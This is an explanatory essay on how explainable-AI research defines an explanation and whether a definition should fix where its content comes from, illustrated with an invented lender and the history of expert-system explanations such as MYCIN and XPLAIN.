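# Definitions of explanation in explainable AI, and whether they should specify the source

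## What is an explanation of an AI system's output, and what is meant by its source?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that studies how to help people understand why an AI system produced its output. This is easy for some systems. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, used rules that people had written, and it could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data instead. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large number of numerical settings called weights, and an engineer who can read every weight may still not know why one loan application failed and the next succeeded. Researchers call such a system a black box. They also use the term for a system whose owner keeps its workings secret, even if those workings are simple.

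XAI methods produce many different things that are called explanations, including sentences, rankings of the inputs, short lists of rules, and photographs with coloured patches over the parts that mattered. There is no agreed definition that settles which of these count as explanations. People disagree about what an explanation should do for its reader. They also disagree, though this gets less attention, about where its content has to come from, and whether an account still explains an output if whoever gave it never looked at the computation that produced it.

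### The parts of an explanation

In philosophy of science, the explanandum is the thing to be explained and the explanans is the account given of it. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) applies both terms to AI, and also uses explainer for whoever supplies the account and explainee for whoever receives it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) applies the terms to an image classifier. The explanandum is the network's decision to give a certain picture a certain label, an algorithm called GradCAM does the explaining, and the explanans is the heatmap it produces.

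The explainer and the system it explains can be separate machines. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) imagine a man who tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. Because the app is explaining a different system, it makes sense to ask how it got its information about the coffee machine.

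The literature uses "process" in two ways. *GFGE* (2026) calls explanation both a product and a process, meaning the activity of selecting and arranging information. In the dispute over sources, "process" means the computation that actually produced a given output, as opposed to other computations that would have produced the same one. For example, a program can return 12 for "3 × 4" by multiplying, by adding 4 three times, or by looking the answer up in a table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction for neural networks. An account can match only a network's outputs, or it can also match, layer by layer, the intermediate values the network computes to reach them. They speak of explanatory faithfulness only in the second case.

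The source of an explanation is where its information comes from, which may be the process that produced the output, outside observation of inputs and outputs, or some other system. Its presentation is the form in which it reaches the recipient, such as its wording, length, level of detail, and whether it is a picture or text. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) separates the two. It calls an explanation introspective if its information comes from the process behind the decision and keeps its symbolic meaning. Introspective explanations are at one end of a continuum, and accounts by an outside observer or a separate module are at the other. A printout of every weight in a network comes directly from the network but is useless to almost everybody, while a fluent paragraph can come from any source. Sheh and Monteath warn that end users may have no way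 of telling which kind of explanation they have been given.

A related term, post-hoc explanation, covers any account that a separate method, or a separate run of the system, produces after the output.

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes the process that produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on the difference and illustrate it with a fictional system that marks the supposedly important words in a text. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with odd-looking marks and would do better at their task, so the explanations would be useful even though they never reflect how the system reached an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also want people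 to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

### Surrogates, importance scores and readable models

A surrogate model is a simple model, often a short set of if-then rules, trained to imitate a complex model and offered as an explanation of it. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models give the same output. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write fidelity as 1 − L(E, B), where B is the complex model, E is the surrogate, and L is the average disagreement between them over the data.

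Fidelity varies a good deal in practice. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour near a single case. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) turned LIME's explanations into rules on three credit and loan datasets and checked them against the real model. The false positive rates, which count cases where the rule predicts a positive decision but the model gives a negative one, were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the original model is any good. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that tracked a neural network closely but predicted the actual data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

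A feature-importance score is a number indicating how much an input variable contributed to an output. Some methods calculate these scores by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes, while others calculate them from quantities inside the model. The definition of "contributed" also varies between methods.

A model that is interpretable by design needs no second model to explain it, because it is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes. She reports that it predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that interpretability by design is a claim that has to be checked like any other.

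### An invented lender

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who lives in one particular postcode and approves everyone else. The case is invented, and so are its numbers. There are 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from the postcode, and it is a poor district:

| | In the postcode (all refused) | Elsewhere (all approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under 40,000 | 190 | 20 |
| Income of 40,000 or more | 10 | 780 |

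An analyst who cannot see inside the model collects its decisions and fits a surrogate rule, "refuse if income is under 40,000". The rule approves 10 people in the postcode whom the model refused, because they earn at least 40,000, and refuses 20 people elsewhere whom the model approved, because they earn less. It therefore disagrees with the model on 30 of 1,000 decisions, which is a fidelity of 97%.

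Yet the rule uses income, which is not an input to the model. If one of the 190 applied again with her income raised to 60,000, the model would still refuse her, but it would approve her if only her postcode were changed. The surrogate predicts 97% of the decisions correctly, but it is wrong about what the decision depends on for every applicant.

Higher fidelity would not have helped. If everyone in the postcode earned under 40,000 and nobody elsewhere did, the surrogate would match the model's output in all 1,000 cases and still use the wrong variable. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with an example in which two input variables always vary together. The black box uses one of them, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity uses the other.

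The same mistake can occur with importance scores. One popular family of scores uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method reveals an applicant's details one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Before any details of our refused applicant are revealed, her chance of refusal is 200 in 1,000, or 0.20. If her low income is revealed first, the chance rises to 190 in 210, about 0.905, and her postcode adds the remaining 0.095. If her postcode is revealed first, the chance rises to 1 and her income adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives income a score of 0.35 and postcode 0.45.

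The calculation can also hold her income fixed and draw the postcode at random from all 1,000 applicants, as if income and address were unrelated. The expected refusal rate then stays at 0.20 whatever she earns, so income scores 0 and postcode scores 0.80. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the choice between the two calculations in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and they think the right choice depends on the application. The problem also arises outside toy examples. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model of mortality that did not use body mass index. Scores that are true to the data still gave the index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which the model did use.

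Rudin describes a similar real dispute. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and Rudin argues that COMPAS may well use only those two. If so, ProPublica's model matched many of the scores by using race, which COMPAS did not use.

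The same mistake can also make a model look better than it is. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that openly used race and gender, then built surrogates to hide this. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, showing each student either the model's actual rules or one of three surrogates. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1% said yes. Of those who saw a surrogate that mentioned jail records and missed court dates but neither race nor gender, 88% said yes. That surrogate had a fidelity of 98.2%. Another surrogate, which did mention race and gender, had a slightly higher fidelity of 98.9%, but only 10% of those who saw it said yes. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap is still too wide to attribute to the small difference in fidelity. The students could judge an explanation only by its plausibility.

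### True accounts from outside, doubtful ones from inside

An outsider can explain the lender's decision correctly without opening the model. The analyst went wrong by passively collecting decisions in which income and postcode went together. Another outsider, with no more access, could submit the same application repeatedly, changing one field each time. If changing the income, age or employer makes no difference but changing the postcode flips the decision, then "The model refused you because of your postcode" is a true account of the process, even though the outsider never saw it.

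Explaining an output by how it depends on the inputs is a standard technique. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling a refused loan applicant what change would have led to approval, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. They state that this shows how the decision depends on external facts and does not describe the algorithm's internal logic. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) states that anyone who can change the inputs and watch the output can observe which input caused the decision.

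With this method, the outsider learns that the postcode matters but not how the model uses it. The model might check a blacklist of addresses or look up a default rate for each district. Changing one field at a time can also miss factors that matter. If the model also refused anyone with a past default, an applicant with both a past default and a disqualifying postcode would still be refused when the outsider changed only one of them, so neither would seem to matter.

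Information from inside a model can mislead about what an output depends on. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. They deleted sentences one at a time and measured how far each deletion shifted a model's answer, which requires no access to the model's internals. For the open models, whose internals they could see, they also recorded attention, a set of numbers that show how heavily a model draws on each part of the text and that people often read as a sign of importance. Attention looked much the same across models, but for the median pair of models, one model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how the other responded to deletions. Differences between the models must explain some of that shortfall, but not most of it, because the deletion effects in one open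 model accounted for about 40% of the variation in another's.

The remaining kind of source is another system. Researchers who cannot inspect the internals of a commercial model often study an open model instead. Judging by the 40% figure, the sentences that influence the open model are only a rough guide to those that influence the commercial one.

### Four things a definition might do

A definition of explanation can treat the source in four ways. We can distinguish them using the lender's case if we add an engineer who reads the postcode rule directly from the model's code.

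- **Require that the content come from the process.** The engineer's account qualifies. The outsider's does not, although it says the same thing and is just as true.
- **Require that the content be true of the process.** A definition of this sort is called factive: a false account is not a bad explanation, it is no explanation. The engineer and the outsider both pass and the income rule fails, whatever its fidelity. Leue and colleagues end up close to this position. Their initial definition has no such condition, and their revised one adds that the information must be "provably correct". They also want explanations to be deducible from correct models of the system, so in practice their condition restricts the source as well.
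- **Require that the source be stated.** Even the income rule can pass, provided it carries a label to the effect that an analyst fitted it to the model's decisions from outside and that it agrees with 97% of them. An unlabelled copy of the same rule fails, and so does the engineer's account if nobody says where it came from.
- **Require none of these.** Whatever helps the recipient understand counts as an explanation, and source, faithfulness and fidelity become measures of how good it is. The income rule is then an explanation, and a poor one.

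A definition can also require an explanation both to come from an inside source and to be true. Under that definition, the lender's customers could get only the engineer's account, and only if the lender let an engineer inspect the system.

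## How do published definitions of explanation differ?

XAI authors often write their own definitions of "explanation", and these definitions differ. Palacio and colleagues collected twelve sources, of which nine define "explanation" and five define "interpretation". Two of the twelve give almost the same definition to different words. Biran and Cotton use "interpretation" for the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, while Dam and colleagues use "explanation" for a measure of how far a human observer can understand the reasons behind a decision. Explanation in this last sense is a quantity, but other authors define it as a simple model, a set of input features, an activity or a conversation.

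These differences affect who counts as having given an explanation in the lender's case: the analyst with his income rule, the outsider who resubmitted the same application with one field changed, or the engineer who read the code. We can compare the definitions by asking what the explanation is about, whether its recipient must understand it, whether it must be true of the process, and whether it must come from the process.

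### Definitions by approximation

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that recent work had concentrated on simplified models that approximate the true criteria behind a system's decisions. They consider such models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a system will decide and how it might break. Approximating the criteria is harder than approximating the decisions. The analyst's income rule, for example, produces decisions close to the lender's but uses very different criteria. Most definitions in this family require only that the model's decisions agree with the system's.

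*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method for calculating importance scores from Shapley values. The paper argues that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a simpler substitute. It calls this substitute an explanation model and defines it as any interpretable approximation of the original model. It also proposes treating every explanation of a prediction as a model itself.

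The explanation models they study all have the form g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ. Each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each φ is the effect credited to that feature. Lundberg and Lee set three conditions:

- **Local accuracy.** For the case in question, the effects must add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness.** An absent feature gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

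They prove that only the Shapley values meet all three.

All three conditions concern outputs. Suppose two models give the same output for every input, including inputs with features missing, but calculate it differently. The consistency condition implies that neither model's scores can be lower than the other's, so the scores are identical. SHAP therefore cannot distinguish two processes that compute the same function, such as the programs that find 3 × 4 by multiplying and by repeated addition. Lundberg and Lee also support SHAP with user studies, in which its scores agreed better with human intuition. This agreement is evidence of plausibility.

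The definition in "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also leaves the source of an explanation unspecified. The paper shows that six earlier methods fit the definition, so their results count equally as explanations, even though the methods obtain their numbers in very different ways. LIME queries the model from outside, while layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a neural network's layers. Shapley regression values require retraining the model on every subset of the features and comparing the predictions. With ten features, that means 1,024 models, only one of which made the decision.

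Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define an explanation as an interface between humans and a decision maker that is both comprehensible and "an accurate proxy of the decision maker". They measure accuracy as fidelity to the black box's outputs, so an explanation can be accurate without giving the reasons for those outputs.

Their formal definition of explaining a whole model has two steps. One function takes the black box b and a dataset and returns a comprehensible surrogate model c that mimics b. A second function takes c and returns explanations of the logic behind c rather than b. In the lender's case, an analyst could satisfy this definition by correctly describing how the income rule works.

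The definition for a single outcome differs slightly, because the function that produces the explanation also receives the black box as an input. However, the definition doesn't specify what the function must use from the black box. Guidotti and colleagues can guarantee that an explanation describes the logic that made the decision only when the designer builds a comprehensible model from the start.

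Guidotti and colleagues also ask whether an explainer can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the explainer knows all the features that the black box uses. They found too little in the literature to discuss either issue. Yet the outsider and the analyst in the lender's case differed only in this kind of access.

*Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on explanations that make unfair models look fair, repeats the definition from Guidotti and colleagues, except that an explanation is a proxy of the "decision process" instead of the decision maker. Taken literally, the new wording is much more demanding, because an accurate proxy of a process would have to follow its steps. But the paper's example of explaining a model is finding a decision tree that approximates the black box well, where the test is still whether the outputs match.

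*Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, by Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, defines explaining an object X as turning it into an object X′ that a given agent can interpret more easily. The agent may be a person or a program. The paper writes I(X) for how easily the agent can make sense of X, so I(X′) must be higher than I(X). The same X′ may be clearer to one agent but not to another, and the two agents then have to discuss it.

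"Out of" suggests that X′ has to come from X. But when Ciatto and colleagues apply the idea to AI, they speak of searching for the new model as well as building it. They require only that it address the same problem as the original and behave similarly on the same data, within a chosen tolerance. A decision tree trained on the original data, without using the neural network, would meet these requirements if its outputs happened to be close enough to the network's.

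Ciatto and colleagues also quote Rudin, who describes an explanation as a "separate model" meant to reproduce most of what a black box does. Rudin objects to such explanations and wants people to use readable models instead. Her wording has the unusual consequence that the engineer who reads the postcode rule from the lender's code has not given an explanation, because the rule comes from the code itself and not from a separate model.

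Definitions by approximation are practical because anyone who can run both models can check whether an explanation qualifies. But the check measures fidelity, and the income rule passes with 97% fidelity.

### Definitions by cause

An older tradition defines explanation in terms of causes. Palacio and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1986 described an explainer as someone "in possession of some information about the causal history of some event" who tries to convey it to someone else. The explainer may fail to convey the information but must have it. The analyst with the income rule does not have it, so on Lewis's account he cannot explain. The engineer and the outsider both have it, and Lewis's definition does not specify how they must have got it.

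*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation as a collection of features "that have contributed for a given example to produce a decision". The features must belong to a domain that people can understand, such as pixels or words. Vilone and Longo used nearly the same definition in 2020, according to the collection by Palacio and colleagues.

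The words "have contributed" make the definition factive, so pixels highlighted by a heatmap belong to the explanation only if they played a part in the decision. But Montavon and colleagues also state that they want only a functional understanding of the network, not an account of its inner workings, so the explanation can omit the computation between the inputs and the decision.

It also depends on how one measures a contribution, which Montavon and colleagues describe several ways to do. In sensitivity analysis, an input's score is the square of the rate at which the output changes with it. In another method, suited to certain kinds of network, the score is that rate multiplied by the input's value. For example, if a model computes 3a + b, and a = 1 and b = 10, the output is 13. Sensitivity analysis gives a score of 9 to a and 1 to b. Multiplying rate by value gives 3 to a and 10 to b,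 which add up to the output.

By one measure a contributed more, and by the other b did, though both calculations are correct. Montavon and colleagues explain that the measures address different questions. For a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis identifies what would make an image more or less like a car, while scores that add up to the output identify what makes it a car. Someone who accepts the definition still has to choose between these questions to determine which features belong in the explanation.

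*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* takes its definition of explanation from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and her co-authors adapt this idea to explain beliefs. On their definition, q explains someone's belief that p if the person would stop believing p if q were false. The belief can be wrong. A person might trust a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, and the star sign would explain the trust even though it has no bearing on the stranger's honesty.

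An explanation of an algorithm's score names the variables and values that led to it, and gives other values that would have changed the score if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and her co-authors prefer the smallest possible changes, though they think several different examples will often be more useful than the single smallest one. This kind of explanation has to be right about how the score depends on the inputs, but not about how the world works outside the algorithm.

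Philosophers of science have objected that many XAI definitions leave open what an explanation consists of. Defining an explanation as an accurate proxy, or as a more interpretable object, gives no way to recognise one by its parts. A definition in terms of important features is more specific, but it leaves unclear why a list of features should explain anything. These philosophers propose using James Woodward's manipulationist account of scientific explanation, which requires an explanation to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

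One definition requires an explanation to contain a generalisation that relates changes in a cause to changes in an outcome, and a statement of the cause's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must yield the outcome that occurred. It must also correctly yield at least one different outcome that would follow if somebody intervened to change only the cause.

The statement "The model refuses everyone in this postcode and approves everyone else, and this applicant lives there" meets these conditions. The income rule does not, because changing an applicant's income never changes the decision.

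The requirement of an intervention is essential. A looser version for black boxes would require only that the generalisation match the model on the actual input and on at least one other input with a different output. The income rule passes that test because it correctly gives a refusal for a low earner in the postcode and an approval for any of the 780 applicants elsewhere who earn 40,000 or more.

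The manipulationist account excludes much of what XAI methods produce. A heatmap shows which pixels mattered, but it contains no rule for how changing them would change the label. A single counterfactual is also insufficient. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough does not learn what would happen at £40,000. She will probably guess at a rule, and the guess may be wrong. Defenders of the account reply that heatmaps, though not explanations, can still be valuable for finding faults, such as a tank detector's reliance on the sky.

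Under this account, one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation is more accurate, covers more cases or uses suitably abstract terms. A list of every address that the lender has refused matches its past decisions, but "refuse anyone in this postcode" is deeper because it also covers addresses from which nobody has applied yet. These criteria do not concern the process in the narrow sense, since the programs that multiply, add repeatedly or look up an answer all fall under the same generalisation.

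### Definitions by the recipient's understanding

Researchers who bring philosophy and psychology into XAI often distinguish three meanings of explanation. The first is a cognitive process, in which the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The second is a product, the resulting answer to a why-question. Such questions usually contain a contrast, such as why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her. The third is a social process, in which the explainer passes on enough knowledge for the recipient to understand.

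On this social-science account, showing someone a complete chain of causes may not count as explaining, because a layperson may not understand it. The account places fewer restrictions on where the causes come from. People often infer the most likely cause from an effect, as a doctor does from symptoms, and they can do this without seeing the mechanism. A justification describes why a decision was good, and it need not describe how anyone reached the decision.

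*Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, by Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, quotes Mueller and colleagues, who describe explanation as an interaction between what somebody offers and the learner's knowledge, situation and goals, not as a property of a text or diagram. On this view, the same sentence could be an explanation for the engineer but not for the applicant. The passage doesn't require the sentence to be true, so someone who came away with a confident but mistaken idea of the lender's model might still have received an explanation.

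Palacio and colleagues also include the recipient, but they define explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts. If only another machine uses the description, they regard it as part of a verification system. They mean facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as a network's weights, the equations that connect them, or the gradient for a particular input, which measures how the output or error changes as the input changes.

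This definition appears to tie explanations firmly to the inside of the model, but Palacio and colleagues use a separate word, interpretation, for assigning meaning to an explanation. Suppose a heatmap has high values around a chicken's beak. Presenting those values, which are facts about the calculation, is explanation, while claiming that the network recognised the chicken by its beak is interpretation. Most people would want that claim from an explanation, but it is also the part most likely to be wrong.

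### Definitions by content

Some definitions identify an explanation mainly by what it is about. Wachter and her co-authors report that existing literature typically uses "explanation" for "an attempt to convey" an algorithm's internal state, or the logic by which it reaches a decision. Their own definition departs from this usage.

The word "attempt" has odd results. Suppose the lender's engineer misreads the code and tells the applicant that her age counted against her. The engineer has attempted to convey the model's logic, so the false statement counts as an explanation. The outsider who correctly tells her that the postcode made the difference has not given an explanation, because he makes no claim about the model's logic. Lewis's definition uses a similar word, "tries", but his explainer already has correct information and can fail only in passing it on.

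Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as something that presents "(aspects of) the reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" of a model in terms that humans can understand. They use "reasoning" for how the model reached a particular decision, "functioning" for its internal workings and data structures, and "behavior" for how it operates overall, which an observer can learn from inputs and outputs alone.

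Nauta and colleagues' definition says "and/or", so an account of behaviour is enough by itself, and "aspects of", so the account can be incomplete. The analyst's income rule, presented as a summary of the lender's decisions, therefore qualifies. Nauta and colleagues chose the wording to include different types of explanation. They say it was inspired by van Lent and colleagues, who coined the term XAI. Van Lent and colleagues had described an ideal in which the user could follow a chain of reasoning from an order, through the system's knowledge and inference, to its behaviour, so an account of behaviour alone would give the user only the end of that chain.

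This definition does not require an explanation to be correct. Nauta and colleagues instead treat correctness as one of twelve properties that researchers should evaluate when judging an explanation's quality. That is reasonable if researchers do evaluate correctness, but they often did not. The review covered 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an XAI method. About one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing, and only one in five tested the method with users. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, which does not count as explanation under the manipulationist account.

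Rizzo and colleagues come closer to specifying the source. They divide an explanation into evidence, which is any information stemming from the model, and the meaning people attach to it. But their evidence can come from the model's input-output mapping as well as its internals, so the outsider's experiments on the lender would count.

Rizzo and colleagues also describe the process more exactly than most. They treat a model as a chain of transformation steps, each of which turns one set of features into the next. Different functions can produce the same result at a given step. For example, a network that tells zebras from salmon could be using stripes and gills, or savannahs and rivers. They consider it an open problem to find out which function a complex model has learned. They treat faithfulness as a property that an explanation can have or lack, so someone who misreads genuine evidence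 can still end up with an explanation.

People who agree on what happened can therefore describe it differently, depending on which definition they use. If an engineer calculates a gradient correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it, Palacio and colleagues would call this a sound explanation with a faulty interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues would call the explanation itself unfaithful, because they count the interpretation as part of it.

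### The definitions compared

In the table, "true of the process" includes being true about which inputs or causes led to the output.

| Definition | What it explains | Must the recipient understand? | Must it be true of the process? | Must it come from the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and Lee | A model's prediction | It must be interpretable | No, it approximates outputs | No |
| Guidotti and colleagues | A decision maker | It must be comprehensible | No, outputs must match closely | No |
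| *Fairwashing* | A decision process | It must be understandable | The wording suggests so, the formal test does not | No |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Any object, including a model | It must be clearer to some agent | No, outputs must match closely | Unclear ("out of") |
| Rudin | A black box | Not specified | No, it replicates most behaviour | No, it is a separate model |
| Lewis | An event | No, trying to convey it is enough | Yes, about causes | No |
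| Montavon and colleagues | One decision | The features must make sense to people | Yes, about which inputs contributed | No |
| *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, own definition | One output | Not specified | Yes, about dependence on inputs | No |
| Manipulationist account | One outcome | No | Yes, at least approximately, about dependence | No |
| Social-science account | An event | Yes, in the social process | It must refer to causes | No |
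| Palacio and colleagues | Facts about a model | It must help a person understand | The facts must be true, their interpretation is separate | In their examples, yes |
| *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, usage reported | Internal state or logic | No, an attempt is enough | No | No |
| Nauta and colleagues | Reasoning, functioning or behaviour | It must use understandable terms | No, correctness is a measure of quality | No |
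| Rizzo and colleagues | A model's conclusion | Someone must interpret the evidence | No, faithfulness is a measure of quality | From the model, including its inputs and outputs |

The definitions by cause require truth most clearly. They exclude the income rule and accept the postcode, but they allow an explainer who has never seen the code. Far fewer definitions restrict where an explanation comes from. Rizzo and colleagues do, but their condition is broad enough to include ordinary observation from outside. None of the fourteen definitions clearly requires an explanation both to describe the internal computation correctly and to get its content from that computation.

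### Recent usage

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) has no settled position on whether a false account is an explanation. It describes an AI explanation as showing how or why a system got from a given input to its output. This wording suggests that an explanation must be true, since one can normally show only what is the case. But the paper then lists seven faults that an explanation can have, and the first is being unfaithful, as when an explanation cites employment stability and the model does not use it. In practice, then, the paper treats an unfaithful explanation as a bad explanation rather than as no explanation at all, although its title puts the word in quotation marks.

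Their account of a good explanation is also in tension with that list. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits well with the recipient's mental model, the person's internal picture of how something works. They acknowledge that a good explanation depends on the person, the purpose and the circumstances, and they call the problem ill-defined. Later they warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice from an AI system because the explanation does not conflict with what the doctor already believes. Such an explanation fits the doctor's mental model very well, so a definition based on fit must also require faithfulness.

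They also attribute the "attempt" wording to Wachter and her co-authors as their definition of an AI explanation, and they take the word as a sign of how complex the problem is. In the original, Wachter and her co-authors were describing how other people used the term. A reader who knew only the later paper would think that Wachter and her co-authors defined explanation by the algorithm's internal logic, when they argued that an explanation need not include it.

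Martens and colleagues are more careful about what an explanation should explain. They distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The lender's analyst may have found a reasonable answer to the second question, since a low income can make a loan harder to repay, but it is the wrong answer for an applicant who wants to know why the system refused her.

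## How did the source come to be treated separately from the presentation?

The question of where an explanation gets its content arose with expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying rules that people had written. Engineers could understand the programs by reading the rules, but doctors and other users often couldn't follow explanations that repeated them. Researchers who tried to make the explanations clearer soon disagreed about how far they could depart from the program's own reasoning.

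### Rule traces

The earliest explanations had no connection to the program's reasoning. Programmers guessed what users might ask, wrote the answers in advance and stored them with the code, a method known as canned text. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, give the example of a 1972 program for evaluating electrolyte and acid-base disorders. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, points out that a programmer can change the code and forget to change the text, which then no longer describes what the program does. Canned text also requires the programmer to foresee every question.

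MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, explained itself using its rules. When it requested a fact, the doctor could type "WHY", and MYCIN would display its current goal and the rule that needed the fact. When it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "HOW" to see the rules that had led there. Both answers require a trace, a record of the steps the program has taken. The program produces this kind of explanation by shortening the trace and translating it into English.

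Swartout worked on a similar program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which colleagues at MIT had built to help doctors prescribe the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to use because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. An early version of the program could explain itself by translating its own code into English. One such explanation was that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. Because the translation came directly from the code, it continued to match when the code changed, whereas canned text could become outdated.

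However, the translation also reproduced everything in the code that had nothing to do with medicine. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the program reported setting the factor to 0.67, but also adding myxedema to one list and removing it from another. The program needed the list changes to keep its records, but a doctor would only wonder what they meant. It never stated plainly that it was going to lower the dose. Swartout adds that such explanations are only as clear as the variable names the programmer chose.

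### The reasons behind the rules

In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. He did not formally analyze the recordings, but he noticed three kinds of question. Some people asked how the program had calculated something, which a trace can answer. Some were unsure what the program's questions meant, such as whether a patient's kidney function counted as "stable" if it was steadily abnormal. Others wanted to know why a recommendation was sensible. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

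The program did not contain that answer, so no trace could have supplied it. The program needed only the instruction to reduce the dose. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers knew the medical reason when they wrote the rule but did not put it in the code.

His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the expert system and recorded its reasons. It started from two bodies of knowledge. The first described causes and effects. For example, high calcium and low potassium both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Digitalis also increases it, and too much can lead to a fatal rhythm. The second contained general principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous.

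XPLAIN began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals until it reached operations that a computer could carry out. To anticipate poisoning, it searched the causal knowledge for any finding that could combine with digitalis to produce a dangerous change. It found high calcium and low potassium and wrote a rule for each. The record of these steps formed a tree, with the general goal at the top and the finished code at the bottom.

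When the new program requested a patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", it could follow the tree upwards from the current step. It explained that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. When it then requested the calcium level, its explanation was shorter and noted the similarity to potassium.

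XPLAIN obtained this information from inside the system, but not from the computation that set the dose. Deleting the record of reasons would not have changed any patient's recommendation. If an explanation must come from the process that produced the output, "I reduced the dose because calcium was above 10" qualifies, but the statement about automaticity does not, because it comes from the earlier process of writing the program. Doctors wanted both statements. Swartout counted both as explanations and called the second kind a justification.

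His justifications were also more closely tied to the system than those in the social-science account. In that account, a justification can be any good reason for a decision, whereas XPLAIN gave the reason it had actually used to derive the rule.

### Fidelity as a requirement on the source

Swartout and his colleagues developed the same idea into the Explainable Expert Systems framework, a set of tools for building programs that include a record of their own design. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list nine requirements for an explanation component. The first is fidelity, meaning that an explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. This is close to what later writers call faithfulness and differs from the fidelity of a surrogate model.

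Moore and Paris also require the explanation component to produce its text directly from the knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. They argue that a system changes over its life, and nobody can guarantee that text written separately will still describe it. They restrict the source to keep the explanation true, and they see no other reliable way to do so.

Most of Moore and Paris's remaining requirements concern the recipient. An explanation should follow normal patterns of human conversation and suit what the user knows and wants, and the system should be able to explain things another way if the user doesn't understand. They thus treated source and presentation as separate requirements in 1991, and built a system intended to meet both.

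They illustrate it with a program that advises people on improving their Lisp code. The program recommends replacing one command, SETQ, with another, SETF, because SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable". If the program's record of the user shows that they do not know this term, it adds a definition. An expert and a beginner therefore receive different explanations, although the facts in both come from the same knowledge that produced the recommendation.

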